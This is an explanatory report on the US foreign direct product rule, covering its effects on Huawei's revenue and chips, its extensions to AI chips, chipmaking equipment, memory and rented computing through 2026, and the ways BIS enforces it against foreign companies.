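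The consumer business, which is mostly phones, accounts for nearly all of Huawei's 2021 revenue decline. Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021* reports that the unit's revenue fell by almost 50%, to 243.4 billion yuan. That is a drop of about 240 billion yuan, out of a total decline of 255 billion. Revenue from telecom carriers fell by only 7%, and revenue from other business customers rose by 2%, according to TechNode (2022).

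The half-year figures also fit a company that was using up its stocks. Converge Digest reports consumer revenue of 135.7 billion yuan for the first half of 2021, 47% less than a year earlier. Subtracting this from the annual figure leaves 107.7 billion yuan for the second half, a further drop of about a fifth, although the second half includes the main season for new phones. (Honor can't explain that further drop, since Huawei had sold it before the year began.)

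The loss of Google's services is the hardest other cause to separate from the rule. Fierce Network cites both chips and Android as reasons for the collapse in Huawei's phone business. Outside China, a phone without Google's app store was hard to sell from 2019 onward, whatever processor it had. Inside China, no phones had Google's services, so losing them made little difference. Huawei's phone shipments there rose by about a third in 2019, after the listing, and collapsed only once it ran short of chips. The rule therefore best explains the losses in China. Both the rule and the loss of Google's services contributed to the losses abroad, and Huawei's accounts don't show how much each contributed.

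The pandemic explains much less of Huawei's decline. The world phone market shrank by around 6% in 2020 and grew by about as much in 2021, when Huawei's shipments fell by some 80%.

Restrictions on Huawei's network equipment mainly affected its carrier business, where losses were small. In November 2019, for example, the US telecommunications regulator barred American carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. Carrier revenue fell by only 7%, and such measures weren't the only cause. Converge Digest links a 31% fall in Huawei's total sales in China to carriers there finishing their 5G networks, although the collapse in phone sales must also account for much of it.

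The rule added to the pressure on Huawei's network business in at least one country. In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The British cybersecurity agency had concluded that the May rule would force Huawei to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar components, and that officials could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

### Licenses for some suppliers

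BIS still allowed some sales to Huawei. In its August notice, it kept the presumption of denial for most items but said it would review applications case by case for foreign-made items that could support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. Qualcomm obtained a license for 4G chips in late 2020, so Huawei's leading phone of 2021, the P50, came with a Qualcomm processor that could not connect to 5G. Intel had a license to supply processors for Huawei's laptops.

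The sums were large on paper. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. A license sets an upper limit, and suppliers often ship much less. Still, these approvals kept Huawei in the phone and laptop business during its worst years, so the effects of the 2020 rules on Huawei are those of a partial ban. (Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, sold to Huawei without a license and later paid a penalty.)

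By early 2023 BIS had largely stopped granting new licenses for Huawei, and in May 2024 it revoked several existing ones, including those of Intel and Qualcomm. A few weeks earlier, Huawei had angered Republican members of Congress by introducing a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI. By then, however, Huawei had a Chinese source of phone processors.

### The Chinese-made phone chip

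Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a new HiSilicon processor, on August 29, 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last shipments to the company. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor with a 7-nanometer process. (The number is a label for a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations with more transistors in the same space.)

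SMIC's factory used American machines too, so under the August 2020 rule its processors for Huawei were subject to the EAR, as TSMC's had been. SMIC needed a license to supply them even though they never left China. Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" violated US law. The rule's text applied equally to both foundries, but TSMC had American customers and suppliers to protect and a government friendly to Washington. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had the Chinese government's support.

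Huawei's sales recovered along with its phone business. Consumer revenue rose 38% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025, when Huawei was again the top phone seller in China, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*. Huawei (2026) reported total revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, about 1% below its 2020 record.

| Billion yuan | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer business | about 483 | 243.4 | 344.5 |
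| All other businesses | about 408 | 393.4 | 536.4 |
| Total revenue | 891.4 | 636.8 | 880.9 |
| Net profit | about 65 | 113.7 | 68.0 |

The total does not show how Huawei's sales have shifted away from consumer products. Its consumer revenue in 2025 was still more than a quarter below the 2020 level, partly because it had sold Honor. Revenue from its other businesses, which include networks, cloud computing and systems for cars, had grown by nearly a third. Huawei has also become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia in AI chips, and some of its AI chips came from TSMC through an intermediary.

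### Crippled or only delayed?

The rule crippled Huawei's phone business within months. Four months after BIS published the May rule, Huawei had lost its foundry, TSMC. Two months after that, it had sold its second brand, and a year later its consumer business was half its former size. Few export controls have hurt a named target so much so quickly, and BIS did not have to penalize TSMC to achieve this.

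The other reading is that the rule started a Chinese effort to replace foreign chips that has outlasted the damage. Fortune (2025) described Huawei as thriving and said it had "adapted" to the sanctions. In 2025 the company spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development, almost 22% of its revenue. The cutoff also gave SMIC a demanding customer with excellent chip designers and no alternative manufacturer, which subsidies alone could not easily buy.

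But this second reading overstates the rule's effect on China's chip industry. The Chinese government had set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, well before the listing, so the rule did not start China's effort to replace foreign chip technology, though it probably made that effort faster and better funded. The 7-nanometer process relied on foreign machines that SMIC already owned or could still buy, and the industry still depends on foreign lithography.

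Huawei's revenue had returned to about its 2020 level by 2025, but a crude estimate suggests that the rule was still reducing it. If revenue had grown by just 5% a year after 2020, far more slowly than in 2019, it would have been about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025, roughly 260 billion more than it was. The estimate is crude because the Chinese phone market has shrunk and Huawei might have struggled even without the rule.

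The rule was meant to keep advanced technology from Huawei, so its effect on the company's chips matters more than its effect on revenue, and the effect on chips lasted. In the fall of 2020, Huawei's and Apple's best phones both used processors made with TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Three years later, Apple's best phone used a processor made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, while Huawei's used one made with SMIC's 7-nanometer process.

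## How far have the chip controls since 2022 extended the rule?

In August 2022 Biren, a Shanghai start-up, presented an AI processor of its own design, which TSMC would make in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule did not stop the deal. Biren was not part of Huawei or on the Entity List, and the rule's old national security version covered only items controlled for national security reasons, which most processors were not.

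Two months later BIS began writing versions of the rule that depend on the item and its destination country. The rule now covers advanced AI chips made with American tools anywhere in the world, and many of the machines that could make such chips in China. The table shows when BIS extended the rule to seven kinds of sale, assuming in each case that the item was made with an essential American tool and that no one in the deal is on the Entity List.

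| Foreign-made item and buyer | Subject to the EAR since | License needed since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI chip, to a company in China | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| The same chip, to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| The same chip, to a local company in the United Arab Emirates | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory on its own, to a company in China | December 2024 | December 2024 |
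| Advanced South Korean etching machine with a Taiwanese chip inside, to a factory in China | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Advanced AI chip, to a local company in Malaysia | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to a German data center that will rent them all to a Chinese company | January 2025 | November 2026 |

### October 2022: from one company to a whole country

On October 7, 2022, BIS created the control-list numbers for advanced AI chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090), and required a license to send either to China. But a license requirement applies only to items subject to the EAR, and most of these chips were made in Taiwan. The advanced computing version of the rule extended the EAR to cover them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which reviews the earlier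 measures, explains that many of the chips came from foreign manufacturers that relied on American software, technology or tools. BIS said it was concerned that China would use the chips to modernize its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance.

Buyers who cannot get advanced chips can still build a large computer out of many weaker ones. BIS therefore wrote the supercomputer version of the rule, which covers any kind of item, even a network switch or a power chip. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 meters square and 3 meters high. A cluster with the same computing power spread through a much larger building therefore falls outside the definition.

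The third addition, footnote 4, extended the rule to some companies already on the Entity List. BIS gave the footnote to 28 organizations, including Phytium, a Chinese designer of supercomputer processors. Phytium had been on the list since April 2021, but that alone did not put the chips TSMC made for it under US law. Huawei had been in the same position between May 2019 and May 2020. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes footnote 4 as the "playbook" for Huawei applied to new targets.

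The advanced computing version was harder to comply with than the Huawei rule. TSMC could obey the Huawei rule by dropping one customer, but the new version required it to measure the chips it made for every Chinese customer. It could still make them phone processors and other ordinary chips. BIS says it designed the controls to affect advanced chip production without significantly disrupting global commercial supply chains, and concedes that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. Chip designers can also design chips that fall just below the controls' published limit.

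### October 2023: weaker chips and buyers abroad

The 2022 control applied only to chips with both a processing performance of at least 4,800 (measured much as total processing performance, or TPP, is now) and a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within weeks, Nvidia had a version for China called the A800, which fell outside the control because its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second, though its processing performance was the same. Nvidia later made a similar version of its next flagship, the H100, for China and called it the H800.

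In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the transfer rate in the definition with performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. A data center chip now falls in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. If a designer splits a large processor into smaller ones, each with a TPP of 2,100 on 300 square millimeters of silicon, each has a density of 7. Each therefore needs a license for China, even though its TPP is less than half of 4,800.

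Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, below the 2,400 at which the controls covered a chip of its density. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that sales of the H20 to China needed a license, and it began granting those licenses that summer.

These changes to the definition also changed the scope of the foreign direct product rule, because the advanced computing version of the rule identifies its products by their control-list numbers. Whenever BIS redefines 3A090, its jurisdiction over chips from Taiwan and South Korea grows or shrinks.

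The other gap in the 2022 controls was geographic. A buyer in a third country could order chips and pass them on to China, and a Chinese company could order them for its own data center in Singapore. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that BIS presented the new package as closing loopholes. BIS extended the license requirement from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also introduced the headquarters test for buyers and wrote it into both the license requirement and the rule. For the first time, two companies in Singapore could face different American rules for the same Taiwanese chip because one had a parent in Beijing.

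From May 2025 until BIS issued its 2026 guidance about a year later, companies were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips reached Chinese companies abroad in that time. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips or suppliers to stop servicing them.

### December 2024: foreign machines and memory

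Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips can try to make them. From 2022, American law restricted US toolmakers' sales to China's advanced chip factories and the work of American engineers there. These controls usually didn't cover a machine built in South Korea with little American content. They also didn't cover many machines that American companies made in their own foreign factories, such as Lam Research's in Malaysia and Applied Materials' in Singapore, unless the parts or technology inside brought them under the EAR.

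In December 2024, BIS responded with two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. They use the same two routes as the versions for chips and add a third, which covers a machine if it contains anything made in a factory with an essential American tool.

Suppose a South Korean company sells a $5 million etching machine to a factory in Shanghai. The company designed it without American technology and built it with Korean tools. But a $10 chip inside controls a valve, and the foundry that made the chip inspected its wafers on a machine from KLA, an American company. If the etching machine is of a listed type, that chip brings the whole machine under US law. Packaging and testing count as production, so the chip would have the same effect if the foundry had used no American tools but another plant had tested it on an American machine.

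The de minimis rule would not have caught this machine, because a Taiwanese chip is not American content. BIS changed that rule too. Part 734 sets the de minimis threshold at zero for the same kinds of machine going to the same places if they contain a listed chip of US origin. A toolmaker that wants to sell to China free of US law would therefore have to remove its American chips and also replace any foreign ones that came from factories with American tools. BIS justified this by saying that the machines contain essential components that no one could produce without US technology. That is true of most modern chips, including those in cars and washing machines, so the argument sets no obvious limit on which products could be covered. The limits on the new versions come from the list of machines and buyers that BIS chose.

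The version for chipmaking equipment, 734.9(k), covers specified advanced machines bound for Macau or any country in Country Group D:5. The footnote 5 version covers most other chipmaking equipment, including fairly ordinary tools, but only for certain buyers. BIS said companies had asked it to name the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and the footnote partly does so. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List on the same day, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024), and applied the footnote to some of them. BIS's April 2026 text also covers any company at a facility in Macau or a D:5 country that makes advanced processors or memory, whether or not the company is on the list.

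As written, the two versions also cover Dutch and Japanese machines, but BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries from the license requirements. The new controls therefore mattered most for equipment from places without an exemption, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

The same package dealt with high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese designer needs even if it has a good AI processor. Huawei had needed a license for this memory since 2020 under the footnote 1 version, but other Chinese designers could buy it freely from SK Hynix and Samsung. BIS put the memory under 3A090 if it can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area, a threshold that every type then in production exceeded. Since the advanced computing version of the rule already covered 3A090, this change to the list put South Korean memory under US jurisdiction.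 Memory already packaged with a processor follows the processor's classification instead.

BIS announced these controls on December 2 but did not require companies to comply with most of them until December 31, so Chinese buyers had four more weeks to order memory and machines.

(BIS also addressed the digital keys that unlock chip design software. A key now has the same classification as the program it unlocks. A supplier that needs a license to send a program to a Chinese designer therefore also needs one to renew access to a copy that the designer already has.)

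### January 2025: jurisdiction over the whole world

In its final week, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went in every country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the license requirements became global, and most companies had to comply from May 15. About 18 close partners would have had largely free access. Most other countries would each have had a fixed allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or around 50,000 H100s.

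BIS gave the advanced computing version of the rule worldwide scope because it needed jurisdiction over a Taiwanese chip before it could require a license to send that chip to Brazil.

After the Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS ignored. That requirement had replaced a narrower one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which did not formally return until the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

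The worldwide scope remained in place through all of this, which Morrison Foerster calls a "major development". The structure of the November rule supports this reading. If BIS had restored the pre-2025 wording, the new license requirement for Malaysia would have had no effect on a Taiwanese chip going to a Malaysian-owned data center, because the chip would not have been subject to the EAR.

A measure that BIS never enforced thus produced the largest single increase in the rule's geographic scope.

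### May 2025: the warning about Huawei's chips

On the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. It named three of Huawei's Ascend processors, the 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned companies anywhere in the world that using them could violate US export law.

On this argument, a Chinese foundry that uses American machines needs a license to supply Huawei, as SMIC did for Huawei's phone processors, and chips made without one are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from knowingly buying, selling, financing, servicing or using an item subject to the EAR when a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS's guidance said such violations were likely for advanced Chinese chips in general, so a buyer who had read it would struggle to claim ignorance.

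This is an exception to the principle that the license requirements apply only when an item moves or its use or user changes. A company in Brazil that runs its own model on its own Ascend chips exports nothing, but its use of the chips is still a violation if it knows that the foundry lacked a license. The exception depends on an earlier violation, so it would not apply to chips that the seller had supplied lawfully.

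BIS was less sure of its position than this account suggests. It first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US controls, but within days it changed the wording to a warning about risk. The legal argument is sound if BIS is right about the facts, but a foreign company has no practical way to check them. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law.

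### September 2025: affiliates of listed companies

BIS had long treated a subsidiary as separate from its parent under the Entity List. A listed company could set up a new firm under another name, and suppliers could deal with it unless BIS listed it too. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to close that gap with the 50% ownership test described earlier.

The rule was broader than a simple majority test because BIS's text counted the shares of all listed owners together and required only one of them to have a footnote. Suppose a listed company with no footnote owns 45% of a Chinese chip designer and a footnote 4 company owns 5%. Together they own 50%, so a foundry would have to treat the designer as a footnote 4 company.

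The extension is not in force. The suspension due to end on November 9, 2026 now runs through January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). (The sentences on ownership still appear in BIS's online text of the regulations, which can mislead a reader who does not know about the suspension.)

BIS's notice gives no reason for the extra two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties them to the truce between the two countries. On November 9, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, also by two months, and attributed this to the latest round of trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The United States has therefore used at least one expansion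 of the rule to bargain with China. That makes it hard for companies to plan, since the status of thousands of affiliates could change in January.

### November 2026: five more countries and rented computing power

BIS still issued a new chip rule ten days after the truce. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule mostly uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term in government documents, but the chips in question are the same.

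BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the license requirement, and in its notice described the risk of diversion there as "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The control on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or 750 of the Korean accelerators in the earlier example. The Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so four racks fall just below the threshold and five exceed it.

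The threshold is a serious obstacle to the largest training runs but a mild one to smaller runs, because it limits how fast a customer can compute but not the total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of those chips, well over twice the threshold, and needed about two months. A company with 760 H100s could do the same work without anyone needing a license in 2.79 million ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months, if it used them as efficiently. Training a model that takes 20 times as much computation would take more than eight years, which no developer would accept.

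A customer might try to get around it by renting 700 chips from each of several data centers. To prevent this, BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across three sites would probably link them in this sense, but running a separate project at each of three unconnected sites probably would not, even if one Chinese company paid for them all. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how capacity is added up, so neither seems settled. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

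The license requirement has one large exception, for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopping site or social media app shows each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat, but the same chips can train a language model. A data center operator whose Chinese customer runs both a video app and a chatbot would have to find out which chips do which job, and the operator often can't see that from outside.

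For other uses, BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies outright. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing future supplies may be enough to make a company comply if it must replace its chips every few years.

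China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS warned that it would watch for third countries whose governments tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system.

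## How does Washington make foreign companies comply?

US agents can't search a foundry in Taiwan or arrest its managers unless Taiwan's government cooperates. Even so, most foreign chipmakers obey the foreign direct product rule, and some give up large orders to do so. The US government has several ways to pressure them.

| Lever | Effect on the company | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter from BIS | Tells it that particular items need a license, so it can no longer claim ignorance | Binds only the company that receives it |
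| Civil penalty | Costs it up to twice the value of the sale, or a little under $400,000 per violation if that is more | BIS can't easily collect from a company with no US assets |
| Criminal prosecution | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and fines of up to $1 million | Prosecutors must prove willfulness and, to jail anyone, get hold of them |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a license to ship it anything subject to the EAR | Loses force as the company finds other suppliers |
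| Denial order | Bars it from dealing in items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying it | Also hurts its customers and its American suppliers |

The criminal penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ChinaTechNews, *Export Controls Without Borders*, 2026). BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case against a foreigner requires an indictment and usually extradition, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

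### Why the supply of tools matters most

The Entity List and the denial order are the strongest of these tools, because either can cut a chipmaker off from American machines, parts, software and service. Etching machines wear out their parts, and engineers from the company that made the machines do much of the maintenance. A foundry that lost this support could run for a while on spare parts, but more and more of its chips would be defective.

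The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shows how fast a cutoff can work. It did not involve the foreign direct product rule, but foreign foundries also depend on US suppliers. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order cutting the company off from US exports, and within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. It paid another $1 billion to have the order lifted.

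Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was about to start making memory chips when BIS put it on the Entity List that October. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and Jinhua couldn't begin volume production as planned. Federal prosecutors also charged the company with stealing trade secrets from Micron, but a judge acquitted it more than five years later.

TSMC's decision to drop Huawei in 2020, before BIS had fined anyone under the new rule, fits the same pattern. But fear of losing tools may be only part of the explanation. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers such as Apple and Nvidia, which couldn't stay with a foundry under a denial order. Both threats gave TSMC a reason to comply, so its behavior can't show which one mattered more.

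The threat works best before BIS carries it out. SMIC had much less to lose when it made Huawei's phone processors because it was already on the Entity List and largely cut off from American service. A company with large sales in China also has to weigh the American threat against Chinese blocking laws, under which China can punish it for complying.

### Seagate and Bosch: companies that misread the rule

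After BIS broadened the Huawei rule in August 2020, the world's three hard drive makers had to decide whether it covered their products. Western Digital, an American company, and Japan's Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate, also American, kept selling to Huawei for another year. It became Huawei's "Key Strategic Supplier" as its competitors withdrew, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*.

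JD Supra reports that BIS alleged Seagate had ordered or caused the shipment of about 7.4 million foreign-made drives on 429 occasions. a&s Adria's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Penalty* puts the sales at more than $1.1 billion between August 2020 and September 2021, which works out to about $150 a drive.

Seagate maintained that its drives were not subject to the EAR. According to BIS's charging letter, the company had considered only the last stage of manufacturing, when the rule required it to consider the whole process. The difference was decisive because essential equipment used at any stage counts. When Seagate settled in April 2023, its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed at the time of the sales that they were legal.

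BIS (2023) called the $300 million penalty its largest in a standalone administrative case, meaning one without a linked criminal settlement. Seagate is paying it in 20 quarterly installments of $15 million. BIS put the penalty at twice what Seagate had earned from the sales, which implies that Seagate made about $150 million and lost about the same amount overall once the penalty is counted. The penalty was only 27% of the value of the sales, while the legal maximum was twice their value, or about $2.2 billion.

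The settlement also includes several years of audits and a denial order that BIS suspended for five years, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes. BIS can activate the order if Seagate breaks the terms, which is a much larger threat than the fine for a company that sells drives worldwide.

Seagate has its headquarters in California, so the case shows little about companies that Washington cannot easily reach. Bosch, the German engineering group, is a somewhat better test, although it too has a large American business. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its German subsidiaries sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without licenses. According to ChinaTechNews, Bosch's compliance staff wrongly thought the rule covered only physical goods and failed to act when other companies warned them of possible problems.

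Bosch reported itself to the Justice Department and BIS before it had finished its own investigation. On June 17, 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute but required Bosch to give up about $11.4 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36.2 million the same day. The BIS penalty was half the value of the sales. As a share of sales, that is almost twice what Seagate paid, even though Bosch had come forward. BIS has either become stricter since 2023 or was lenient with Seagate.

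Both companies concluded that the rule didn't apply to them, and a threat can't deter a company that thinks it is obeying the law. Criminal liability has the same limit because it requires a willful violation, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were unintentional.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has mostly prosecuted smugglers. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, all accused of involvement in smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. Several cases involve chips shipped from the United States, so prosecutors don't need the foreign direct product rule to establish jurisdiction. No foreign chipmaker appears to have stood trial for breaking the rule. The nearest equivalent is the Bosch case, which ended without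 charges.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, may come closer to testing the rule because it concerns Nvidia chips bought abroad. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, suspecting that it was diverting chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and within weeks Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed and put it on its "no sell" list. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case, but no charges were public by December 1, 2026, well over a year after Nvidia stopped supplying the company, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

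### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made its main die (a die is the bare piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuit). TSMC had not knowingly supplied Huawei in the previous four years. It matched the die to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

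Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated 2.9 million. Each of the later Ascend 910C processors contains two such dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million processors.

BIS restricted supply before it pursued any penalty. In November 2024 it sent TSMC a letter restricting shipments of AI chips to Chinese customers if the chips were made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes, and TSMC suspended those shipments within days. In January 2025 BIS added 16 organizations in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. That month it also added its power to send letters like the one to TSMC to section 734.9.

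In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS does not appear to have announced one since. A $1 billion fine would equal about ten days of TSMC's 2024 profit, so it would matter mainly as a warning to other companies.

The case also shows the limits of Washington's strongest threat, which is to cut off a foundry's access to American tools. TSMC had every reason to obey, yet it made millions of dies for a company it had dropped as a customer in 2020. The threat makes a foundry act on what it knows, but the foundry may not know who is really behind an order.

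A foundry may not know what it is making. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons. A customer can understate a chip's performance, and its contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file. Performance is hard to judge even with the file. The customer can also send the dies to another company for packaging, where they become part of a more powerful product. BIS had earlier treated a package with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits.

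### The foundry must show that a chip is harmless

In January 2025, three months after the discovery of TSMC's die, BIS reversed the burden of proof. Under its foundry due diligence rule, any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process counts as a restricted data center chip (3A090) unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. The rule relies on the process and the number of transistors, which these companies can check themselves.

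The easiest way to overcome the presumption is for the designer to be on BIS's approved list. The first version listed 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. BIS also accepts "authorized" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to let the foundry report on their orders every quarter. The foundry must complete a questionnaire for these designers, covering, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

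For other designers, the company that packages the chip could vouch for it. The foundry could do this if it packaged the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and so could any of 24 approved packaging companies. They had to attest that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.)

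BIS defines the transistor count as an approximation, the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. If the process fits 90 million, a 300-square-millimeter die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, but a package that joins two of these dies counts as 54 billion and fails. A designer therefore can't evade the rule by splitting a large processor into two small dies and having them recombined, if the packaging company reports honestly.

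The November 2026 rule narrows these options for some designers. According to Morrison Foerster, the change depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, lists the places as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore and the four other countries that the same rule added to the license requirement. A designer with either link to these places can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption, no matter who vouches for the count.

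| Way to overcome the presumption | Taiwanese designer | Singaporean designer | Chinese designer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS has approved the designer | Open | Open | Closed |
| The designer is "authorized" and the foundry reports its orders | Open | Closed | Closed |
| The foundry packages the chip and vouches for the count | Open | Closed since November 2026 | Closed since November 2026 |
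| An approved packaging company vouches for the count | Open | Closed since November 2026 | Closed since November 2026 |

According to 이, the target is a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia that orders AI chips from Taiwanese or South Korean foundries in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. A genuine Singaporean start-up can still apply for approval, but it has to wait for BIS before a foundry can treat its chips as harmless.

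Chinese designers are in a harder position, because the January 2025 rule bars companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries from the approved list. If a foundry makes them a television chip with a 16-nanometer process, which is about ten years old, it now has no way to show that the chip isn't an AI processor, so it needs a license to ship the chip to China. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days of the rule taking effect (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Morales sees a threat to phone, television and car chips, although BIS had designed its 2022 controls to avoid restricting trade in those chips.

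Compliance was quick again, and BIS didn't have to fine anyone. But the presumption works only as well as BIS's approval process. The original rule gave authorized designers until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval, after which they would keep their status for only 180 days while BIS reviewed their applications. That April, BIS moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. In August, a member of Congress was still urging the government to enforce the rule, Tom's Hardware reported in *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

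### What BIS can't see

The foundry rule doesn't help once a finished chip has left the factory lawfully. Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors, and the distributors sell to resellers, many of them small companies around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for a later diversion unless they had knowledge of it. A foreign reseller is liable, but investigators may need its government's help to see its records.

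BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald blame a small budget and outdated technology for BIS's difficulties, and they judge that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

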